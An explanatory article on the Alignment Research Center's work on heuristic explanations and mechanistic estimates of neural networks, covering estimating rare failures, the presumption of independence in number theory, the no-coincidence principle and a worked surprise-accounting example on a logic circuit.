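# Heuristic explanations of neural networks and surprise accounting

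## What a heuristic explanation is and what it would replace

A heuristic explanation is a formal argument for why a neural network behaves as it does. It assumes that the parts of the network are unrelated except where someone has pointed out structure, and it produces a number, such as an estimate of how often the network gives the right answer. Unlike a proof, it can be overturned by pointing out further structure. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. ARC wants such explanations to predict how a powerful system will behave in situations that no test has covered.

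A neural network is a long calculation that takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. No programmer chooses the individual weights, so someone can inspect every step of the calculation and still have no idea why it works.

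A claim such as "this network is right 95% of the time" also depends on the input distribution, meaning which inputs can occur and how likely each one is. If the network scores 1 on every input where it is right and 0 where it is wrong, the 95% is its average score over the distribution, written E[M(x)], where x is a random input and M(x) is the score on it. Many other questions take the same form. For example, if the score is 1 whenever the network does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of a catastrophe.

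Explaining the 95% means reasoning from the weights and the input distribution to a figure near 95%. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), which presents a collection of very small trained networks, defines an explanation of a trained model in this way, as an estimate of the model's loss deduced from its structure.

### Four ways to support the claim

The usual way to estimate a network's accuracy is sampling, which sets a demanding standard for any rival method. A tester draws inputs at random, runs the network on each and counts the right answers. The expected squared error of the estimate is the variance of the score on a single run divided by the number of runs, so 10,000 runs of a network that is right 95% of the time will typically give a figure within a few tenths of a percentage point of the truth. A larger network takes more compute per run, but its size doesn't affect the precision of the estimate,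 and the tester doesn't need to understand the weights.

Sampling fails on rare events. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC considers a tester who can run a network a billion times. If the network misbehaves on less than one in a billion inputs, the tester may well never see it. Such small probabilities matter because inputs in use can differ from those in the test, which can make misbehavior much more likely. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visiting physicist writes that testing might show that a model does something bad on at most one input in a million, but billions of people may use that model for years, and no feasible number of runs could establish a bound like 10⁻³⁰.

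Knowing the network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple case in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions to hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating each condition separately takes about three million. The visiting physicist compares this to how engineers vouch for a bridge by calculating from loads and weather instead of observing that bridges seldom fall down. The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

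A formal proof removes that kind of doubt. It might establish, for example, that the network is right on at least 90% of inputs, without relying on any unchecked assumption. The most direct proof runs the network on every possible input, which is feasible only for tiny cases. Any shorter proof has to exploit structure, and ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains why this is difficult. A proof must account for every way in which parts of the network could interact, including interactions that are incidental to the behaviour in question. Each one adds an error term, and the proof must use the largest value that term could take. These bounds grow as the proof gets shorter, and the guarantee weakens towards being right on at least 0% of inputs, which is true of every network.

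ARC supported research on such proofs but concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, because a lack of structure is hard to prove. In one of its examples, treating the digits of π as random implies that one tenth of them are zeros. Hardly anyone doubts this figure, but ARC regards proving that no hidden pattern changes it as out of reach.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead want an account of the network's internal algorithm that people can read. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* describes the work as breaking a model into interacting components, or circuits, stating what each computes, and testing its causal effects. A well-known result is the induction head, a small circuit in language models. If B followed A earlier in a text, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again.

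An account of this kind gives insight into a particular mechanism, but it usually covers only part of a model and yields no figure for the whole, so it is hard to tell how much of the 95% it explains. ARC has tried to produce complete accounts, but the largest network it believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters (the adjustable numbers, here all weights). For a network with 432 parameters, its researchers worked out what several neurons compute but could not use this to estimate the accuracy adequately. ARC expects the structures inside networks to be, in general, far too complex for humans to fully understand, though difficulty with a few small models does not establish this for large ones.

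A heuristic explanation doesn't have to be as certain as a proof or readable by people. ARC illustrates the first point with a circuit from an image-recognition network that Chris Olah and colleagues had analysed. In this circuit, an "early curve detector" neuron connects to a "late curve detector" neuron in a later layer through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. A researcher who looks at those weights will naturally conclude that a curve that activates the early neuron tends to activate the late one.

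Examining these two neurons alone is not enough to prove this, because the late detector also receives signals from other neurons, and one of them might be an "anti-early curve detector" that cancels the early detector's contribution. A proof has to rule out such a neuron. In practice, interpretability researchers assume that there isn't one if nobody has pointed one out, and their colleagues accept this as reasonable. A heuristic explanation makes this assumption an explicit rule. The estimate treats signals as unrelated to the curve if nothing is known about them, and it has to change if somebody later finds the cancelling neuron.

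A gap invalidates a proof, but a heuristic explanation can be wrong without any sign of it. An explanation that misses the cancelling neuron looks exactly like one made for a network that has none. ARC hopes that a sufficiently thorough search for structure will make the conclusion robust, and it has ideas, but not yet a finished theory, about how to define "sufficiently thorough" precisely. No one has a heuristic explanation for a large model. In January 2026, ARC wrote that for most of the larger networks in its *AlgZoo* collection, merely matching the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of compute would be a major research breakthrough. All of these networks have fewer than 1,500 parameters.

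### Defeasible arguments, mechanistic estimates and advice

An argument is defeasible if new considerations can overturn it without there having been any mistake in its steps. A footnote in *Competing with sampling* contains about the smallest possible example. Take three random bits, each equally likely to be true or false, and the formula

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

Each bracket is true a quarter of the time. With no known connection between the brackets, the best guess for the whole formula is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Noticing that x₂ appears in both brackets changes the answer to 1/8, because the formula is true exactly when all three bits are true. The first estimate still followed correctly from the information used to make it.

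ARC calls the observation about x₂ "advice". Advice is a string, written π, that describes a network's structure to an estimating algorithm. The algorithm takes the weights and the advice and returns a number, the mechanistic estimate.

"Mechanistic" means that the number comes from the weights by deduction rather than by generalising from sample runs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes reading a network's behaviour off from its weights instead of running the network many times and observing it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's own views, sets the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole network or in its components.

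Mechanistic estimates can be counterintuitive. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs, and a simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0. The algorithm then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. According to ARC, the mechanistic estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero for large n, because the runs show the outputs for only those hundred inputs and give no structural reason to change the prediction for the rest. This estimate would be badly wrong if the network always outputs 1, but ARC replies that there would then be a short explanation of why, which the algorithm should receive as advice. This reply depends on the no-coincidence principle, a conjecture that sufficiently surprising regularities always have reasonably short explanations.

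ARC says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it considers its judgement of particular cases firm enough to guide research. It counts some very crude estimates as mechanistic, such as the estimate, made before any analysis, that a network choosing between ten numbers will be right 10% of the time.

The advice is input for the estimating algorithm, so people would not need to be able to read it. It would be in a formal language and could be as large as the network, and ARC accepts that it may be just as incomprehensible to a human. People would see the resulting estimate, for example a probability of catastrophe, and could train the network further to lower it. ARC therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

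ARC plans to generate the advice with a second algorithm rather than have people write it. The algorithm would run alongside training and record structure as training creates it. ARC would consider it well worth doubling the cost of training to avoid catastrophe. How to do this is largely unknown. In the 2026 essay, ARC's researcher concedes that ARC has no good way of encoding every type of structure and does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

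The approach also faces two long-tail problems. First, a large model's behaviour may depend on a few large mechanisms and a vast number of small ones, including memorised facts, so explaining the large ones would leave much unexplained. Second, the failures that matter most may occur only on very rare inputs, and an explanation of typical behaviour may not cover them. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* accepts that good explanations for every aspect of a model's behaviour will probably be too hard to find, and proposes concentrating on behaviour with potentially catastrophic consequences.

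### History of the research programme

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021. The programme's founding document is the 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Its title refers to the default of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. The paper posed the problem of formalizing this kind of reasoning and, according to ARC's later description, made some early progress. The work had a practical purpose from the start. A formal account of heuristic reasoning might allow a mathematical definition of a "mechanistic anomaly", a case in which something strange is happening inside a network, as Filan (2023) explains in introducing an interview with Mark Xu, one of the paper's co-authors.

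The programme lacked a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In 2024 ARC proposed surprise accounting, which scores an explanation in bits by how much it leaves to coincidence. ARC called the framework informal, with many details missing.

In 2025 ARC reorganised its work around a more concrete test, which is whether its methods can compete with sampling. The test is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, that a mechanistic estimate given suitable advice can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC acknowledged that it previously had no particular benchmark for deciding when its methods were good enough.

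The terminology changed along with the goal. The 2022 paper used "heuristic", and the 2024 account used "heuristic explanations". ARC now prefers "mechanistic estimate", which it treats as essentially a synonym, though the newer term refers more naturally to the number than to the reasoning that produces it.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, after heading AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. By November he had also joined OpenAI's board, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano.

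## Prime numbers and the presumption of independence

Number theorists have used heuristic arguments for about a century. ARC's founding paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), starts from one of their best-known examples, the twin prime conjecture. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the conjecture says that there are infinitely many such pairs. The paper uses the conjecture, which was unproven at the time, to show how someone can reach a confident estimate without a proof.

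### Counting twin primes

According to the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability of roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000 this is about 1 in 14. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is much harder to calculate, because it depends on how the two events are related. Under the presumption of independence, the probabilities simply multiply:

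1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/ln²N.

This argument predicts about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N grows, so the argument also predicts infinitely many pairs.

The same argument also predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, which is false. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only consecutive primes.

Divisibility by 2 also changes the estimate for twin primes, but in the other direction. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, both would be odd a quarter of the time. In fact x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so both are odd half the time, and the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 reduces it. Two unrelated numbers would both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only when x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. In general,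 an odd prime p multiplies it by

(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²,

which is 15/16 for p = 5 and gets closer to 1 as p grows. Together, the corrections for all primes raise the estimate by about 32%.

The correction makes the estimate much more accurate. For pairs up to one million, a version of the calculation that allows for primes becoming rarer gives about 6,250 without the correction and 8,250 with it. The true count is 8,169.

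Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such an estimate might be wrong. The first is chance. A stretch of 100 numbers near 10,000 should contain about one twin prime pair, but finding none or two would not be surprising. The second is that the argument is defeasible, meaning it is open to revision. The probabilities in the argument measure only chance, so even an estimate of 100% could be revised.

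Their example of a complete reversal is the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, which by Fermat's last theorem has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The heuristic argument is to count how many numbers in a given range are nth powers and how many are sums of two nth powers, then assume the two sets are unrelated. This gives a 2.8% chance of any solution for n = 4 and 0.14% for n = 5. For n = 3, it predicts that solutions almost certainly exist but are rare, with about three among numbers up to a million.

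There are no solutions for cubes. Chance alone would produce this result about 5% of the time, so the failed search is only weak evidence of a mistake. The real reason there are none is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This analysis changes the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

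Such reversals seem unusual. Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers can never add up to a fourth power, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. The heuristic was right, and the conjecture was disproved in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because, without a formal standard for heuristic arguments, they had to judge which ones were convincing and could not measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

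### The heuristic estimator

Mathematicians have a formal standard for proofs, so a computer program can check whether each step of a purported proof follows. The 2022 paper proposes an analogous program for heuristic arguments, called a heuristic estimator. In ARC's later notation it is G(X | π), where X is a formal expression for some number, π is one or more arguments about it, and the output is a best guess at X. The estimator always returns a number, whereas a proof checker can't confirm a statement without a valid proof. The estimator has to accept several arguments at once because one argument may undermine another.

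The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- If X is simply a constant c, the estimate is c.
- Estimates are linear: for constants a and b, the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- The estimator respects proofs. Given a proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments it receives.
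- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, since "irrelevant" and "related" have no precise definition. The paper presents no estimator with all six properties, and simple candidates fail. Suppose an estimator takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else provable about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for AB, although 1/4 is the sensible guess. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Whatever A and B are, one of these four products is 1 and the rest are 0, so the products add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

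The best candidate in the paper, a method called cumulant propagation that tracks correlations through a calculation, fails only on respect for proofs. Take three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the method assumes that it is 0. The estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

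1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. Replacing every negative answer with 0 would discard information and could break linearity. In this small case there is a better default: since X and Z are both closely related to Y, their covariance is probably about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. For dependence among larger groups of variables, the authors knew of no similar repair that a computer could carry out in reasonable time.

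The estimator also has to reject spurious arguments, which conflicts with the need to accept corrections. One standard model treats the primes as a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x. It predicts too few twin primes unless it is corrected for small factors. But if an argument could prove any fact about the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property, someone could reach any conclusion by choosing the right property. The paper therefore requires that a formal version of a good argument bring the estimate close to the accepted answer, and that the estimate stay there even when someone adds misleading arguments.

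A valid argument can also make a heuristic estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, so the first estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1. Someone who reveals only the positive terms of a long sum can push the estimate far from the truth. For some infinite sums the estimate never settles, and having two opponents take turns choosing arguments doesn't solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues think this happens only for badly behaved quantities, but they say that if it happened for arbitrary ones, it would call the whole project into question.

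*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a further requirement, the principle of unpredictable errors. An estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any that it could predict. The paper gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, the expected value of each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Given all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true total of 78.

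Before it sees the first digit, the estimator cannot know whether its estimate will rise or fall. Its best guess at its own next estimate should therefore be its present one, 90. The paper calls this iterated estimation, by analogy with a law of probability theory called the law of iterated expectations. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of that set, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A second condition, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between the error in one of its estimates and any other estimate it makes from the same arguments or some of them. If the two were correlated, adding a multiple of the second estimate to the first would improve the first.

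An estimator could satisfy these conditions trivially by recognising expressions that contain G and handling them with a special rule. The paper therefore also considers accuracy, a condition that outsiders can check, which requires an estimator's errors to average zero over a known collection of problems. Stricter versions also require the errors to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors. However, for the natural problem of estimating the average product of several correlated normal variables, the paper proves that computing an accurate linear estimator is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, a task for which computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method.

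ARC has since changed what it wants from an estimator. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by former colleague Matolcsi, an ARC researcher describes a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed. If X comes from a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes that one π of about the same size will help answer typical questions about the network. Small details without structure are left out of π, and the estimator handles them by computing for longer.

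### The no-coincidence principle

All of this assumes that when an estimate is badly wrong, there is an argument that would correct it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar general principle, that if "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) explains that Gowers pairs this with a no-miracles principle. ARC's work concerns coincidences, which are unlikely on grounds of probability, rather than miracles, which conflict with more general expectations about how the world works.

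In 1853, Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1, although a simple heuristic predicts an even split. Mathematicians later explained the difference. The even split should apply to primes and their powers taken together, and the square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 more often.

Anyone who looks at enough possibilities will find some that are true by luck, so the principle can't mean that every oddity has a reason. Hilton deals with this by counting the bits needed to state the coincidence. Ten bits can describe about a thousand possibilities. If each should happen 1% of the time, about ten will happen by chance, and these need no explanation. The principle applies only when coincidences happen much more often than this.

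The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns the idea into a precise conjecture about logic circuits. The circuits are reversible, meaning every step can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence, called P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

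For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. About a thousand should do so, and the probability that none does is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴. For general n, this probability is roughly e to the power −2ⁿ. Some circuits have the property for a simple reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into final ones.

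According to the conjecture, there is a single checking algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. V receives a circuit C and an advice string π, and it meets two conditions:

- for every reversible circuit C that has property P, there is some π of polynomial length that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

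V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks property P. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern. The heuristic probability that it has P is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and it will probably also accept those that lack P, since it may have no way to tell the two apart. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, V could never make this mistake, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists believe that NP = coNP is false.

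To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that for every polynomial-time V, either some circuit with property P has no short advice that V accepts, or V accepts more than 1% of random circuits. Neyman points out that such a proof would not need to exhibit a particular unexplained circuit. ARC expects that nobody could rule out a circuit having the property by pure luck, so the conjecture may be impossible to prove even if it is true. The experimental evidence is slight. ARC generated some small circuits with the property, and it was obvious from looking at them why they had it, but the same may not hold for large ones.

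The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. How much a refutation should matter would depend on how it was reached, because the first condition covers every circuit, and a contrived one that no training process would produce could be enough to refute the conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that the advice exists, and ARC is also betting that it can find the advice efficiently.

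Two later papers extend the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for neural networks that could replace the circuits in the conjecture. They need random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so that a striking pattern would be surprising.

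Dunbar and Aaronson find that in very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, outputs become nearly independent as depth increases exactly when the function each neuron applies to its total is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed totals. The common function that replaces negative totals with zero (ReLU) has a positive average because it never gives a negative result. Even unrelated inputs therefore produce activations with the same positive average. Two inputs with correlation 0 at one layer have a correlation of about 0.32 at the next, and this approaches 1 with depth. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from the function makes its average zero and solves the problem. The proposed coincidence for these networks is that no input in a given set makes every output negative. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the resulting conjecture is true. Their result applies to random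 networks, and for most such functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth.

### The Liouville function and Hadamard matrices

Winer, a researcher at ARC, gives an example where the independence assumption itself is in question. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Winer's estimator treats each value as equally likely to be +1 or −1 and independent of the others, so its initial estimate is 0. Each time it calculates a value, it adds that value divided by 2³⁰ to the estimate and leaves its predictions for the other values unchanged.

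Mathematicians had already proved that the average tends to 0. Winer wrote that the values had not been proved independent, but that their independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis on November 20, 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

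The Riemann hypothesis implies that the sum of the first N values of the Liouville function λ grows hardly faster than √N, like the sum of N independent coin flips. This does not imply that the values are independent, because many sequences with clear internal patterns have sums this small. The Liouville function has such a pattern, since λ(ab) = λ(a) × λ(b). Multiplying a number by 4 adds two prime factors, so λ(4i) always equals λ(i). An estimator that has calculated λ(i) should therefore also count λ(4i), λ(9i) and so on, if they fall within the range. The Riemann hypothesis supports the estimate of a very small average, but the independence assumption behind that estimate needs a correction like the one for small factors in the twin prime count.

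Hadamard matrices are a harder case for the no-coincidence principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Apart from sizes 1 and 2, the size must be a multiple of 4, and the Hadamard conjecture is that a matrix exists for every multiple of 4. But the presumption of independence suggests that there are none of size 668. Two random rows of that length agree in exactly half their positions about 3% of the time, and the grid has 222,778 pairs of rows. If the pairs are independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices among all grids of that size is about 2 to the power −670,000. Once one row agrees with each of the others in exactly half its positions, a parity argument doubles the probability for each remaining pair, but the estimate is still about 2 to the power −450,000.

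Yet a matrix of size 668 exists. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that Alpöge and colleagues announced one in August 2026, along with matrices for every other size up to 2,000 for which none was known, all found with Claude. Anyone can check a matrix with a few lines of code. Nechita accepts one criticism of the announcement, that a giant grid of signs reveals almost nothing about the ideas that produced it.

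A known construction gives a heuristic reason to expect a matrix of this size. Goethals and Seidel showed how to build such a matrix from four repeating sequences of 167 signs that satisfy only 83 conditions. There are 2⁶⁶⁸ ways to choose the sequences, so treating the conditions as independent gives about 2³³⁰ expected solutions, whereas the estimate without this construction was practically zero. For sizes above roughly 170,000, however, the new estimate also falls below one. If the full conjecture is true, the no-coincidence principle implies that there is some further reason that covers the larger sizes. Finding individual matrices, even for every size up to 2,000, doesn't provide that reason.

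### Whether logic and statistics belong in one system

A researcher who spent three months at ARC came to think that the programme was trying to join two separate kinds of reasoning. Statistical reasoning about primes is good at suggesting conjectures, and logic is needed to prove them. On this view, the simple patterns that appear in both are not evidence for a single formal system that contains them. Twin primes would then be a misleading example, because the major theorems about gaps between primes don't come from combining heuristic counts with short proofs.

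The same researcher later withdrew the broad objection after thinking about the no-coincidence principle for circuits. Suppose one part of a circuit tests a mathematical theorem on a finite set of cases and outputs 0 if every case passes. Explaining why that part always outputs 0 requires the theorem. Another part might scramble its input into 100 bits that look random. Those bits are almost never all zero, for the statistical reason that the probability is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A full explanation of the circuit would need both mathematical and statistical reasoning. The argument about cubes already mixes the two, because an algebraic identity overturned a probabilistic estimate.

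The researcher still has reservations about how far this can go, because whether part of a circuit can be treated as random is itself a mathematical question, and the answer may depend on the circuit. A general theory would also run into statements that no proof can settle and circuits whose workings someone has deliberately encrypted. The researcher therefore recommends working on particular systems with clearly stated assumptions before attempting a universal language for explanations.

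## A logic circuit that always outputs TRUE: surprise accounting step by step

According to the no-coincidence principle, a sufficiently surprising regularity has an explanation, but the principle gives no way to tell whether someone has found it. Surprise accounting is ARC's proposed test. It measures how much of the behaviour still looks like coincidence once someone has explained it, and adds a charge for coincidences in the explanation itself:

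total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The lower the total, the better the explanation.

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling a fair coin flip has 1 bit. An event with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, one with probability 1/1,024 has 10, and a certain event has none. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their surprises add. Correctly calling 20 flips in a row, which has about a one-in-a-million chance, has 20 bits of surprise.

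Counting the surprise in the explanation itself stops anyone from explaining a network by listing everything it does. Such a list would leave nothing about the network's behavior surprising, but each entry could have been otherwise, so it adds to the explanation's own surprise. ARC describes this surprise as the number of free parameters in the explanation, or the number of times it worked out for no apparent reason. A reader suggested counting the things that must be true of a circuit for the explanation to describe it. ARC agreed that this was clearer for circuits, and added that a fact contributes no surprise if it already follows from others in the explanation.

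### Four explanations of one circuit

Jacob Hilton of ARC demonstrates the method on a small logic circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The circuit's top and bottom halves both receive all eight inputs. In each half, the inputs go in pairs into four gates, whose outputs go in pairs into two more gates, whose outputs go into one. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Every gate is either an AND, which outputs TRUE when both its inputs are TRUE, or an OR, which outputs TRUE when at least one is. Any input to a gate may first pass through a NOT, which flips it. The arrangement of ANDs, ORs and NOTs looks haphazard, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

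With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so each carries one bit of surprise:

0 + 256 = 256 bits.

This already uses the presumption of independence, because it treats the outputs for different inputs as separate coin flips.

The second explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Two unrelated signals that are each TRUE half the time are both FALSE a quarter of the time, so an OR gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.75. The observation costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each output now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits:

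1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.

The third explanation concerns the NOTs. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs. Eight are where the circuit's inputs enter, followed by four, then two, then one formed by the two inputs to the final gate. In the first eight pairs, exactly one of the two inputs has a NOT. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. This pattern adds 15 bits of surprise, one per pair, and the OR gate still adds 1.

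The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. A correlation of −1 means two signals always differ, and 0 means they agree half the time. At the inputs, the correlation is −1, because a NOT on just one side makes the signals opposite. After the first layer of gates, the correlation depends on the gates, which nobody has compared yet. If one gate in a pair is an AND and the other is an OR, their outputs are always opposite. If both are the same kind, their outputs agree on half the inputs, so the correlation is 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the average correlation is −0.5.

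The same halving happens at every layer. Write TRUE as 1 and FALSE as −1, so that the correlation is the average product of two signals. A gate with inputs a and b then outputs

(s + a + b − sab) / 2,

where s is 1 for an OR and −1 for an AND. The matching gate in the other half has inputs a′ and b′ and its own s′. Multiply the two outputs and average over random choices of s and s′, and everything cancels except aa′/4 and bb′/4. If each pair of inputs has correlation c, the outputs have correlation c/4 + c/4 = c/2. The correlation therefore goes from −1 to −0.5, then to −0.25, and reaches −0.125 at the inputs to the final gate.

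Those two inputs are now both FALSE slightly less often, with probability 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875. The probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125:

16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.

The 15 bits spent on the NOTs reduce the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits, so the total barely changes.

The fourth explanation adds that the gates are opposite too. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. There are seven such pairs, at 1 bit each. The correlation no longer halves from layer to layer, because that happened only when paired gates might be the same. It stays at −1 all the way to the final gate. The underlying rules are De Morgan's laws, one of which is that NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b). The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, and any statement joined to its own negation by an OR is always TRUE:

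23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The fourth explanation needs the third, even though the third gains almost nothing by itself. Without the pattern of NOTs, either input to the final gate might have a NOT, so the two signals would be as likely to agree as to differ. Noticing the opposite gates would then add seven bits to the explanation without reducing the remaining surprise. Noticing every pair of the NOT pattern except the last adds 14 bits and leaves the probability of TRUE at 0.75, which raises the total to 121.25. A search that added one such fact at a time, and kept it only if the total fell, would stop at the second explanation.

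### When to stop looking

Hilton judges whether a better explanation is likely to exist by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, which is also measured in bits. For example, selecting one possibility out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. If the two figures match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC later used this comparison to define full understanding, which an explanation gives if its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network.

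The optimisation is known in this case because Hilton built the circuit. He randomly chose the seven gates in the top half and which of their 14 inputs would have a NOT. He then used De Morgan's laws to make a negated copy of that half, and joined the two halves with an OR. A completely random circuit of this shape would involve 45 random choices, for 15 gates and 30 possible NOTs. Hilton's method makes 21 of these choices at random and fixes the other 24.

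The circuit is therefore the product of 24 bits of optimisation, while the explanation takes 23 bits. The difference comes from the final gate's inputs. Hilton put a NOT on neither of them, but the explanation requires only that both or neither have one, since the output is always TRUE in either case.

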